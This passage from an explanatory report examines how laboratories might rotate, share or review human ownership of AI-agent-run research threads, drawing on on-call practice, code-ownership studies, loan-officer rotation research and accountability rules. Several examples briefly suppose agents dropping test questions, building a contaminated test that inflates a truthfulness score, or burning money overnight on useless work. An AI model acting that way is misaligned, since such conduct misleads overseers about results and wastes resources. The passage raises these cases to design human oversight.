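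The team also made larger changes, such as switching to a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Progress soon stalled, and they switched back. They later abandoned run 11, their first full-scale attempt, and continued with a new series, run 12. Decisions like these determine what the experiment is, and in an AI-run thread the owner would make them.

The engineers passed on this history in a logbook, where they recorded incidents, decisions and the purpose of each experiment. The software recorded every curve automatically, but *Infrastructure and platforms for training* explains that the curves show that a setting changed or a run stopped, not why. Anyone coming on duty could see from the curves that the learning rate had dropped on Tuesday, and read in the logbook what their colleague had been worried about. Agents' logs can also record a change without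 the reason for it.

The most instructive mistake came before the main run, when a bug in the code that split the model's calculations across many chips spoiled some of the early experiments. The team discovered it only later. An engineer on duty could have kept those experiments running on healthy machines without knowing that the results were worthless, because an alert can only catch a problem that someone has thought to look for.

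OPT-175B therefore shows that researchers can take turns overseeing one long experiment when they agree on its aim and write down their reasons. Meta did not repeat the run with one permanent overseer, so nobody knows whether taking turns helped. The aim also stayed the same, and the team mostly copied settings from published models. In a thread where agents look for new ideas, each new owner would have much more to disagree with.

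### Agents on the night shift

Agents now do much of this monitoring, and OpenAI's agents succeed without human help in 79% of cases, according to the estimate in EconoTimes. As a rough illustration, if agents had handled Meta's 35 manual restarts at that rate, people would have had to step in about seven times in two months. The real number could be quite different, since monitoring at OpenAI in 2026 covers more than replacing broken machines did in 2021.

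Agents weaken the fatigue argument for rotating people, because seven interruptions are far less tiring than 35. But if agents handle the routine failures, the person on call gets less practice. They see only the strange failures, a few weeks apart, and may have forgotten how the system works. Google has the same problem with engineers who are on call too rarely, and simulated failures would help here too.

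Agents can also go wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the AI bills of the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Agents spending at that rate would use up about $14,000 if they started on a useless line of work at 6 p.m. and nobody checked until 9 a.m. An on-call colleague could pause them and leave the owner to decide whether the work was useless.

### A rota for six researchers

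Suppose a laboratory has six researchers and six threads, and rotates the owners after each three-month term. Each thread has a deputy who becomes its next owner. The table shows each thread's owner, with the deputy in brackets.

| Thread | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (Ben) | Ben (Carla) | Carla (Dan) | Dan (Eve) |
| 2 | Ben (Carla) | Carla (Dan) | Dan (Eve) | Eve (Finn) |
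| 3 | Carla (Dan) | Dan (Eve) | Eve (Finn) | Finn (Ana) |
| 4 | Dan (Eve) | Eve (Finn) | Finn (Ana) | Ana (Ben) |
| 5 | Eve (Finn) | Finn (Ana) | Ana (Ben) | Ben (Carla) |
| 6 | Finn (Ana) | Ana (Ben) | Ben (Carla) | Carla (Dan) |

Each researcher always owns one thread and is deputy on another. All six threads change hands at the end of each quarter, so there are 24 handovers a year, and each researcher gives up four threads and takes over four. On 1 April, for example, Ana hands thread 1 to Ben, takes over thread 6 from Finn and starts to follow thread 5.

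The time rotation takes depends on the length of each handover. Suppose a handover takes two days of the old owner's time and five of the new owner's, and a deputy spends half a day a week following the thread. In a working year of 44 weeks, or 220 days, each researcher spends 28 days on handovers and 22 as a deputy, a total of 50 days, or 23% of the year. Permanent deputies would also need the 22 days if the owners stayed in place, so rotation itself adds 28 days per researcher. For all six researchers, that is 168 days, about three quarters of one researcher's year. If new owners need ten days instead of five, the total rises to 288 days, more than one researcher's full year.

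In return, five people will have followed each thread closely by the end of the year, four of them as its owner. An unexpected departure also does less damage. If Carla resigns in May, Dan can take over thread 2 at once, because he has been its deputy since the start of April. Until the laboratory finds a replacement, he will own two threads and thread 1 will have no deputy.

The deputy has three months to prepare, about as long as the Mountain View team had. But that team could ask Kirkland for help after it took over, and here the former owner is immediately busy with two other threads. The laboratory would have to set aside some of Ana's time in April for Ben's questions. She will be less useful later because she has no role on thread 1 for a year after she leaves it, whereas an engineer in Google's team of eight is back on duty within weeks.

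All six handovers also have to fall on the same day. If Ana handed thread 1 to Ben a month early, Ben would own two threads and Ana none. So for a few weeks each quarter, every thread in the laboratory would have a new owner.

The laboratory could avoid this by working in pairs. Ana and Ben would swap threads 1 and 2 every three months, each acting as the other's deputy, and the other pairs would swap in different months. There would still be 24 handovers a year, but each researcher would have only two threads to know and would always be involved in both. This is much closer to an on-call team, since the same two people would look after each thread. But only those two would know it, and if they disagreed about its direction, they could reverse each other's decisions every quarter.

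Neither version covers nights. If the six researchers also shared a weekly on-call rota with a primary and a secondary, each would be on duty one week in three, above Google's limit of one in four. If agents responded first and called one person when they got stuck, each researcher would be on duty one week in six. The laboratory could adopt that rota without changing who owns any thread.

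## The case for sharing ownership or rotating only the second reader

The rota for six researchers gave every thread a new owner each quarter, partly so that more people would come to know it. A laboratory can spread knowledge with less disruption by making the whole group responsible for a thread and letting anyone redirect the agents, or by keeping the same owner and rotating only the deputy or reviewer who follows the work.

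### Collective code ownership

Kent Beck made collective ownership part of extreme programming, a way of developing software that he created in the 1990s. Under collective ownership, any programmer may change any part of the program. Suppose Ben finds a bug in a module that Ana wrote, and Ana is on holiday. If the module belongs to her alone, he has to wait or build an awkward workaround in his own code. If the team owns it, he can fix the bug directly, and he learns something about the module that will help the team if Ana leaves. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023) reports that advocates also hope developers will feel responsible for the quality of the whole system.

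Martin Fowler, another early advocate of these methods, compared three kinds of code ownership in 2006. Under strong ownership, only a module's owner may change it. Under weak ownership, each module has an owner, but colleagues may change it while the owner monitors their changes. Under collective ownership, the whole team owns all of the code. A research thread would have weak ownership if colleagues could start experiments on it but one researcher monitored the results.

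Extreme programming combines collective ownership with other practices, such as working in pairs and running automated tests after every change. If Ben breaks Ana's module, a test should fail within minutes. Research threads have few such tests. If Ben tells the agents to drop a hypothesis that Ana had good reasons to pursue, they will, and the code will run as well as before.

Borg and colleagues cite surveys in which about half of 109 experienced agile developers, and 43% of 79 in Pakistan, used collective ownership. In a larger Finnish survey, it came last among 16 agile practices. Their own data come from 40 codebases at 18 companies. For each of 48,644 changes to a file, they calculated the share of all changes to that file made by the same developer. The share was below 10% for 29% of the changes and above 90% for 22%. So about half of the changes came from someone who either barely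 knew the file or had done nearly all the work on it. The researchers don't know how many of the companies were aiming for collective ownership, but it evidently doesn't come about by itself.

Sharing also slows work more when the code is in a bad state. Developers with a share below a tenth took 45% longer to make small changes to the worst code than to healthy code. Developers' time on the project made almost no difference to how fast they resolved issues. These results need some caution, because only 1% of the changes involved the worst code, and all three researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the tool that graded the code. But a thread full of half-abandoned scripts may well slow down an occasional contributor in the same way, unless agents can explain the scripts reliably.

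### Ten teams and their copied code

*Governing the Commons* (Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2024) is a study of part of a company that began with collective ownership and moved towards weak ownership as it grew from 18 contributors to as many as 63. In 2021, its teams divided eight software components among themselves. Each team agreed to fix warnings and improve the tests in the components it had chosen, but anyone could still change anything.

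The researchers counted code clones, passages that developers copied instead of reusing. A clone does no harm at first, but somebody may later fix a bug in one copy and forget the other. They cite an earlier study of five systems in which 52% of clones had changed inconsistently and 15% had caused faults.

They collected 31,007 changes to files over 35 months. About 93% of these added no clones, so they would have learned little from simple averages. Instead, they built a statistical model to estimate how many clones a team would add, given the size of the change, the complexity of the file and the number of clones already in it. Team Blue had chosen a component called Uranus, and Team Red had chosen Jupiter. The model estimated that, for similar changes, each team would add about half as many clones in its own component as in the other team's.

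This is better evidence than a simple comparison of teams. If Team Red were just more careful, it would have done better in both components, and if Jupiter were just harder, both teams would have done worse there. But the teams probably chose components they already knew, so the pattern may reflect familiarity rather than taking responsibility. Team Blue was also rebuilding Jupiter's main business process and admitted to copying a lot of code in a hurry. Sundelin and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. The company's architects, who had no component of their own, added fewer clones than most teams almost everywhere.

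The study's title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", Garrett Hardin's argument that people will ruin a resource they own in common. Later research found that communities can look after shared resources under conditions that include good monitoring, frequent personal contact and a moderate pace of change. Sundelin and colleagues suspect the same is true of code. Six researchers who share an office would have the personal contact, but agents working day and night could change a thread much faster than the group can monitor it.

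### When everyone could act

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to leave action to others when several people could act. Suppose six co-owners see in a shared channel that a score has jumped from 0.40 to 0.97. Each may find the jump suspicious but assume that someone else is checking it. If all six are equally responsible and nobody checks, no particular person is at fault.

Engineers at Meta often send a code change to a whole team for review without naming anyone. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 engineers that tested whether this slowed reviews. For half the engineers, the software also picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the review to that person. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. The reviewers showed no sign of rushing, and changes that already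 had a named reviewer did not wait longer.

Rigby and colleagues measured speed, not how many errors the reviewers found. The effect was also modest, since most of the reviews would have happened anyway. But a code change has an author who is waiting for an answer and can send a reminder, whereas a doubt about a research result may have nobody waiting, so a group could neglect it for much longer.

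A group can avoid much of this by sharing the thread and still naming one person for each open question, just as Google's on-call teams have a primary and a secondary. Ben might have to explain the 0.97 by Friday while Carla decides whether to change the dataset. Somebody would still have to notice when the two answers conflict and decide what the agents do next. If the group gives this job to one person, the thread more or less has an owner again.

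### How to calculate a bus factor

In 1994, someone asked on the mailing list for the programming language Python what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. The person had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Python had a bus factor, or truck factor, of 1, meaning that the loss of one person could stall the project.

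Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate this number from a project's history. They first work out who knows each file well enough to maintain it, using a formula with weights from earlier research:

degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and A is the number that everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for it.

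Suppose Ana created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it five times. Ana's score is 5.46 and Ben's is 3.34, or 61% of hers, so only Ana is an author. If Ben makes another ten changes, his score rises to 4.98 and hers falls to 5.14, so both are authors.

The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Suppose a program has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Carla of files 8 to 10. Without Ana, six files still have an author. Without Ana and Ben, only Carla's three do, so the bus factor is 2.

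Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The bus factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files one includes. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, had a bus factor of 250 with its installation recipes and 2 without them.

They also asked the projects' developers about the results. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but they agreed in only 53% that losing those people would cause trouble. Many thought somebody else would step in. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines a surviving project as one that attracts new key developers after all the old ones have left, and at least two of the 133 projects had done this. One of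 them, homebrew-cask, had thorough documentation and developers willing to teach newcomers. In the other, some problems went unsolved for a long time before a new maintainer volunteered. When Avelino and colleagues asked what would soften such a loss, developers mentioned documentation far more often than anything else.

Agents make the bus factor harder to measure. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) reports a simulation of 24 projects under five levels of AI use. The bus factor changed in 87 of the 120 cases and fell in 86 of them, by a median of two developers. Like the measures of code ownership, the formula doesn't count agent-written code towards anyone's expertise, so an AI-run thread could have a bus factor of 0 even if three researchers understood it perfectly. A laboratory would do better to list who can explain each part of the thread, such as the dataset,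 the grader and the reasons for the last change of direction, and then remove people from the list in the same way.

### Choosing reviewers to spread knowledge

People can learn about code by reviewing it as well as by writing it. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, studied five large open-source projects, including the programming language Rust. They call a file "at risk" if at most one active developer knows it. On average, 80% of files are at risk if only people who have changed a file count as knowing it, but this falls to 33% if its reviewers count too.

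The second figure is based on the assumption that a reviewer knows as much as an author. Hajari and colleagues acknowledge that authors usually know more of the details, although an expert reviewer may know more about how a file fits with the rest of the program.

Teams tend to ask the person who knows the code best to review it, which is good for the review but leaves the knowledge where it was. In 2020, Mirsaeedi and Rigby proposed a recommender called Sofia that sometimes chooses a reviewer who has more to learn. Hajari and colleagues extended it to take account of workload. When knowledge of a file is scarce, both versions score each candidate as follows:

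score = share of the files that are new to the candidate × share of the past 12 months in which the candidate was active × candidate's share of all the project's commits and reviews in that year

The last two factors estimate how likely the candidate is to stay. Suppose a change affects four files. Ben knows three of them, was active all year and did 10% of the project's work, so his score is 0.25 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.025. Dan knows one file but was active for only six months and did 2% of the work, so his score is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0075. Eve also knows one file, was active all year and did 8% of the work, so she gets the review with the highest score, 0.75 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.06. Candidates must know at least one of the files, so nobody reviews a completely unfamiliar change.

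Sofia uses this score only if two or fewer people know one of the files. Otherwise it picks a recent expert, and the newer version, SofiaWL, picks an expert who has few reviews waiting.

Hajari and colleagues tested the recommenders by replaying more than 80,000 past reviews in order. In each review, they replaced one randomly chosen reviewer with the recommender's first choice, who then counted as knowing the files in all later reviews. They replaced the same reviewers for every recommender to make the comparison fair. The table shows the average change from what really happened. Expertise is the share of the files the reviewers already knew, and a negative figure for workload means the work was spread more evenly.

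| Who gets the review | Expertise | Concentration of workload | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has changed the files most | +11% | −2% | +26% |
| Whoever would learn most | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Whoever is most likely to stay | +16% | +13% | −18% |
| Whoever scores highest on learning and staying together | −24% | 0% | −30% |
| Sofia's choice | +7% | +1% | −29% |
| SofiaWL's choice | +3% | −12% | −28% |

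Choosing whoever would learn most put many more files at risk, because it favoured people who soon left and took their new knowledge with them. A laboratory that used interns and short-term visitors as second readers might lose knowledge in the same way. Sofia did much better while spreading knowledge in only 17% to 30% of reviews, depending on the project. A laboratory could similarly assign a newcomer to the parts of a thread that only the owner understands, and somebody experienced to the rest.

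The simulation assumes that people always accept the recommendation. At Meta, Rigby and colleagues first used past data to test a recommender that favoured less busy reviewers, and it appeared to cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73%. In a live trial, the cut was 18%, because engineers skipped unsuitable suggestions and chose someone further down the list. The reduction in files at risk could shrink in the same way. An owner in a hurry will probably prefer a deputy who already knows the thread.

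### Job rotation in software companies

Some software companies move developers from one project to another. *Benefits and limitations of project-to-project job rotation in software organizations* (Santos, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) combines a review of earlier research with interviews at a Brazilian software company. It reports eight benefits, nine drawbacks and two effects that could be good or bad.

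The benefits of rotation included more varied work, more exchange of knowledge, higher motivation and less monotony. But rotation was hard to plan, increased people's workload and mental effort, caused conflicts within teams and lowered productivity for a while. Developers also got less feedback from others and less of a sense of completing a whole piece of work. Effects on specialisation and friendships were mixed, because not everyone wants to become a specialist and a move can bring new friends but separate old ones.

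This list shows what can happen, but not how often or how much. The interviews covered 28 people on four projects at one company, with no comparison group. Only one of the 17 earlier studies in the review was mainly about job rotation, and it looked at developers who moved into customer support. The interviewees' company moved people when a project needed them or when they asked for a change, not on fixed dates, which is closer to ordinary reassignment than to planned rotation of owners.

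*Work Design and Job Rotation in Software Engineering* (Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reports a later survey of 126 professionals at 40 companies. People who rotated more often reported more burnout and less satisfaction, and were less likely to feel that they did a whole piece of work. The last of these was the only effect that appeared in both the interviews and the survey. The sample was not random, and the paper gives the direction of the correlations but not their size. The dissatisfaction may also have come before the rotation, if unhappy developers ask to move more often.

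If rotating owners does deprive them of a sense of completion, that is a reason to rotate only the reviewer. The owner can then still follow a thread from the first question to the last result, which the reviewer never expected to do.

### What an owner learns that a reviewer may not

Suppose the six researchers keep their own threads all year and rotate only the deputies. Ana owns thread 1 throughout, and Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve each spend three months as her deputy. By December, five people have followed the thread closely, as many as when the owners rotated. If a new deputy needs two days to catch up and the owner needs half a day to brief them, these changes take each researcher ten days a year, compared with 28 when the owners rotated.

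But four of the five people have never had to run the thread. When the agents propose four follow-up studies, Ana has to pick one and live with the result for weeks. If it fails, she finds out what was wrong with her judgement. Dan may have advised against that study, but being wrong has few consequences for him, and he may have moved on before the result arrives. He also hears mainly about the options Ana thought worth discussing. The bus factor doesn't capture this, because it includes Dan as soon as he can explain the thread, even if he couldn't lead it.

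The gap in understanding between owner and reviewer is probably smaller in AI-driven research than in ordinary software work, because the owner hasn't written the code either. A deputy who reruns an important experiment may understand it better than an owner who approved it from a summary. The deputy's main weakness is a lack of practice in making decisions.

A laboratory could provide some of that practice without changing the owner. When Ana takes two weeks off, Dan could run the thread with full authority to stop experiments and start new ones. If he has to call her before every decision, the thread still depends on her, however many reviews he has done. Two weeks is too short to see the results of most research decisions, so a full term as owner would teach him more. None of these studies measured how much more, or whether it would be worth the extra 18 days a year for each researcher.

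## Whether rotation makes owners more candid or less responsible

Rotation can change what owners are willing to admit. Suppose Ana has begun to doubt a result she reported two months ago. If she will own the thread indefinitely, she can keep quiet and hope that later experiments bear it out. But if Ben takes over in April, he may find the problem himself, and her colleagues will then know that she either missed the error or hid it, so she is better off reporting it first.

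Rotation can also make her careless. An experiment she approves in March may not finish until Ben is in charge. If it turns out badly, people may not be able to tell whether she chose it poorly or he ran it poorly. The best evidence on both effects comes from loan officers.

### Why an officer might confess before a handover

In *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini model the argument for candour mathematically and test it at a bank. Their 2008 working paper of the same title gives the details.

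In the model, a loan officer cares only about how skilled the bank thinks she is. She sets the terms of a loan and watches the borrower for signs of trouble. A skilled officer's loans are more likely to turn out well, and she is also more likely to notice signs of trouble. Bad news therefore counts against her as a lender but in her favour as an observer. She can't invent bad news, because a report needs proof, but she can hide it, because the bank can't distinguish an officer who saw nothing from one who kept quiet.

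Suppose the bank starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is skilled. Skilled officers' loans are sound 80% of the time and unskilled officers' loans 20% of the time. When a loan is in trouble, a skilled officer notices in 75% of cases and an unskilled one in 25%. If she reports a bad loan, the bank revises its estimate:

chance that she is skilled = (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43

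The same kind of calculation gives the bank's estimate in the other cases, if it expects officers to report what they see.

| What happens | Chance that she is skilled, according to the bank |
|---|---|
| She reports the bad loan | 43% |
| She hides it and keeps the borrower | 52% |
| She hides it and her successor finds it | 8% |
| She hides it and her successor finds nothing | 62% |

Without rotation, she hides the loan, because hiding it leaves her at 52% and reporting it leaves her at 43%. With rotation, her successor has an even chance of noticing the trouble and no reason to conceal it, because someone else made the loan. Hiding the loan would then leave her at 35% on average, so she reports it.

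This depends on the successor being good at finding problems. If the successor would catch only one hidden problem in ten, silence would leave her at about 49%, so she would keep quiet. It also depends on how much credit she gets for noticing. If skilled officers noticed trouble in 60% of cases and unskilled ones in 40%, reporting would leave her at 27% and silence at 40%, even if the successor found half of all problems.

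In the model, the loan officer also has a reason to hold back bad news until shortly before the handover, because a loan in trouble may recover before anyone else sees it. Rotation should therefore make officers honest only late in their terms.

### Loan officers in Argentina

The bank in the study lent to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina. Every month, an officer gave each borrower a risk rating. Officers used their judgement to assign ratings from 1 (safest) to 3, while 4 and 5 were for firms already in default or foreclosure. Bank policy recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. The data cover 100 officers and 1,248 firms.

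Hertzberg and colleagues used the three-year rule because the bank often moved firms in default to a specialist, which would have made a simple comparison of firms that changed officers with firms that did not misleading. An officer's chance of losing a borrower was below 5% a month for the first two and a half years and rose above 15% in months 34 to 36. Officers could predict this date because it depended only on when the bank had paired them with the borrower, not on the borrower's finances. The median firm also dealt with seven banks, whose ratings went into a central register. If a firm got into trouble, the other banks would lower its rating too.

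Over the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default within 12 months than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the gap in default rates was 28 percentage points. Officers also downgraded firms during that year, by an average of 12% of a standard deviation, which means much of what they had been holding back was bad news.

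The ratings improved just as much where the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the expectation of a handover was enough. A second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements and past payments, showed no such pattern. Officers had evidently gone on collecting the facts as before but gave their opinions more honestly.

The effects on their careers explain why. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If the successor made the downgrade instead, the previous officer's career suffered between two and five times as much (the working paper gives two different ranges). The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were already established, didn't change their ratings as a handover approached, and bad news did them little harm. A laboratory's most eminent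 researchers might not respond to an approaching handover either.

The study is good evidence that people admit problems shortly before a handover. It is much weaker evidence that rotation keeps them honest, because the bank rotated these officers and still learned almost nothing from their ratings for much of the second year. It also cannot show how they would have behaved without rotation. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could choose handover dates at random, so that officers would always have to expect one. A laboratory could try this too, but it would lose the planned date that gives an owner time to write notes and a deputy time to prepare.

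The bank's results can be reconciled with Google's practice of writing postmortems without blaming anyone, even though officers at the bank confessed because being found out would have been worse for them. In the model, candor depends on the difference between those two outcomes. A laboratory can widen that difference by lowering the penalty for confessing or raising the penalty for hiding a mistake. It could promise that owners who report their own mistakes will lose nothing, and still treat hiding one as serious misconduct.

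### Crop loans in India

In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found a very different result at an Indian bank that also rotated its officers after about three years. They distinguish hard information, such as a firm's accounts, which someone can hide but others can check, from soft information, which others can't check. An officer's impression that a farmer is honest, or has relatives who would help in a bad year, is soft information.

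The bank lent to small farmers who kept no accounts and filed no tax returns. Each loan lasted exactly a year, and the farmer repaid it all at the end, so there were no instalments to give early warning. Officers left a branch between their 33rd and 39th months there. An officer in the second year could therefore expect to collect a new loan personally, whereas one in the 30th month knew that a successor would have to collect it.

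If a loan fails after one officer hands it over to another, the bank cannot tell whether the first officer chose a bad borrower or the second neglected a good one. Bhowal and colleagues argue that this gives both officers less reason to make an effort.

They studied 43,771 loans from 14 branches and 44 officers, and based most of their tests on the 29,353 loans from officers who left on schedule. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to default than that officer's earlier loans. The gap was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month. The overall default rate was 63% because any farmer who missed the due date counted as a default. Many paid later, and the bank came to consider 27% of loans bad debts.

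Loans that passed from one officer to another were 42 to 48 percentage points more likely to default than the rest. This might happen only because new officers don't yet know the borrowers. To test this, the researchers looked at officers who stayed longer than planned and so collected some loans they had expected to hand over. These loans were still at least 15 points more likely to default than loans the officers had always expected to collect. No successor handled these loans, so the officers had probably chosen the borrowers less carefully.

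Another test compared loans made in the seven days before a handover with loans made in the seven days after it. The earlier loans were 39 points more likely to default, although the new officer managed both groups for nearly the whole year. Either the old officer had chosen worse borrowers, or the new officer put less effort into borrowers someone else had chosen. The evidence that new officers put in less effort is weaker, as Bhowal and colleagues acknowledge. It rests mainly on defaults continuing to rise with the share of the year that a loan spent under the new officer.

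Towards the end of their terms, the officers made less effort on everything except the one point that anyone could check. They were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, because a past default was in the bank's records, where a successor could find it.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The Argentine officers had to worry about accounts, regular payments and other banks' ratings, while the Indian officers had almost nothing of the kind. One study also measured how honestly officers reported on old loans, while the other measured how well they chose new ones. An owner in the last month of a term could become both more candid about past results and less careful about the next experiment.

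### New executives and old loans

Bank executives also seem to find it easier to give up on loans that someone else approved. People often put more money or effort into a failing project because they were responsible for starting it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) looked for this in nine years of data from 132 Californian banks. When senior managers left, banks set aside more money for expected losses and wrote off more bad loans. Losses and write-offs did not predict which managers would leave, which makes it less likely that the banks were simply dismissing people over bad loans.

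Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found that, in a working organisation, giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one reduced escalation, but only under some conditions.

New owners may write off more work without judging it more accurately. A new executive can blame a large loss on the previous management, and any loan that recovers later will make the new team look good. Similarly, a new owner might declare a thread hopeless in the first week and take credit for whatever survives. Hertzberg and colleagues found no sign of this in Argentina, where the ratings that loan officers gave just before and just after a handover were equally good at predicting default. However, those officers had to prove any bad news they reported. A laboratory could likewise ask a new owner for evidence before letting them abandon an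 inherited hypothesis.

### What a successor can check in a research thread

The agents' code, results and logs provide much more hard information about an AI-run thread than a lender has about a crop loan. But an owner's main work is to make judgements, and many of those are soft.

| Part of the thread | Can the next owner check it? |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.97 | Yes, by repeating the test on new data |
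| Whether the code does what the summary describes | Yes, with enough time |
| Whether the agents dropped 150 questions from a test | Yes, if the new owner thinks to look |
| Why the last owner gave up a hypothesis | Only what they wrote at the time, which may not be the whole reason |
| How carefully the last owner read the agents' reports | Hardly at all |
| Whether another choice of experiment would have worked better | Rarely, because nobody ran it |

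Some of the hard information will in practice go unchecked, as soft information does, because a successor won't have time to check most of the logs, and the departing owner knows this. Having agents search the logs should raise the chance of finding a hidden problem, if the successor asks the right question.

The Indian results suggest that owners near the end of a term might leave tidy code, complete logs and reproducible scores, because a successor can check these, but put less thought into which experiments to run. A laboratory that judged handovers by the state of the files would not notice the problem. With three-month terms and experiments that take a month, it would affect everything an owner starts in the last month.

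Owners can turn some soft information into hard information by writing down a prediction before they see a result. Suppose Ana approves a $20,000 experiment in her last week. She could write that she expects an improvement of at least five points, that she would give up the hypothesis if the improvement were below two, and that her main worry is the automatic grader. When the result arrives in May, her reasoning is on record and she remains responsible for it, while Ben answers only for how he ran the experiment. She could still write a careless prediction, but colleagues could compare her predictions with the results over several terms to see how good her judgement is.

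### An error that surfaces two owners later

Suppose Ana owns a thread from January to March, Ben from April to June and Carla from July to September. In February, the agents build a test to see whether a training method makes a model more truthful. By accident, half the questions are near-copies of questions in the training data. Ana approves the test after reading a two-page summary. The model's score rises from 60% to 80%, and she writes in her handover note that the test is sound. Ben relies on the note and in May recommends the method to another team. In August, Carla has the agents write new questions, and the model scores 62% on them. It had scored 98% on the near-copies because it had memorised them.

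*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort out who is responsible by separating being answerable, which means owing other people an explanation, from being to blame. An answerable person may be able to justify what they did by showing that it wasn't wrong, or they may have an excuse, which concedes the mistake but gives a reason why blame would be unfair. Blame is appropriate only if they have neither.

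Baum and colleagues also argue that answerability is "strict", meaning it doesn't depend on fault. Somebody who sets agents to work can take precautions beforehand, and so owes an explanation of those precautions even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. This covers cases where an owner supervises agents conscientiously and still doesn't know about the step that went wrong.

| Who | What they answer for | What might justify or excuse them |
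|---|---|---|
| Ana | Approving the test and calling it sound | She had the agents search for copies, and the search found none |
| Ben | Recommending the method without testing it again | Ana's note described a specific check that he had good reason to trust |
| Carla | Relying on the test from July to August, and putting things right now | She ordered new questions as soon as she understood the thread |
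| The laboratory | Giving owners enough time and suitable tools | It had set aside time for checks, and the owners had used it for other work |

Carla wasn't involved in February, so she did nothing wrong then. But only she now has the authority to withdraw the claim, warn the other team and find out which other results relied on the test. She must do this whether or not Ana was at fault. If the agents' search tool had been broken, its developers would also bear some responsibility.

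None of these people can reduce their own share of responsibility by pointing to the others. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it, and hold that two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The account covers one person supervising one or more agents and leaves shared oversight to later work, so applying it to three successive owners extends it. It still suggests a reply to the worry about Indian loan officers. A bank that must divide blame between two officers may end up blaming neither, but it can ask both for an explanation.

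An explanation is worth little if nobody can check it. If Ana had written nothing, she could claim she had warned Ben that the test was provisional, and he could deny it. The laboratory would then be in much the same position as the Indian bank.

The date matters too. In early July, Carla would have lost nothing by reporting the bad test, like the Argentine officers in their first six months. By late September, she would have had results of her own that depended on it. A laboratory could therefore ask every new owner for a written list of doubts about the thread within the first few weeks.

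### What existing rules require

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has a rule on handovers between senior managers. Under *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, a firm must take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need by the day they start. Its guidance says the handover material should cover unresolved or possible breaches of the rules, state what to deal with first, and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The firm should also try to obtain the predecessor's opinions, for example in a signed handover certificate. The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* applies this to banks, larger insurers and some other large firms, not to AI laboratories.

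The guidance specifically covers soft information. A certificate can prove that Ana held her opinion of the test on 31 March, but not that the opinion was reasonable. The firm also has a duty here, so if a manager leaves a poor note, both are at fault.

Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that the same regime's regulators considered making AI a separate responsibility and decided against it. Instead, whoever runs a business area is accountable for the AI used there, even if nobody has asked them to be, and regulators can penalise them personally if they can't show they took reasonable steps. On that principle, Carla would be accountable for the agents on her thread from her first day.

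Singapore took a broader approach on 22 January 2026, when it launched what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. One of its four parts concerns making people "meaningfully accountable". According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, organisations should allocate responsibilities clearly over an agent's whole life, and agents should ask for human approval at certain points. In some systems, each agent should have a supervising person or department to authorise its actions. A laboratory could therefore make a department the supervisor and still rotate the owners within it. Somebody would have to record who made each decision, such as approving a test, so that person could later be asked to explain it.

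Scientific authorship lasts longer than any term of ownership. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, expects every author to be accountable for the whole work and to help resolve questions about its accuracy. It therefore does not accept AI systems as authors. If Ana and Ben publish the 80% result, both remain its authors after Carla takes over the thread. But the rule depends on publication, and much of what a laboratory's agents produce is never published.

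Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose shared infrastructure to track credit, accountability and liability as research tasks pass between people and agents in different institutions. For a single thread, a laboratory can start with a much simpler record of who approved what, such as a name and date beside each important decision.

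### When the owner is only someone to blame

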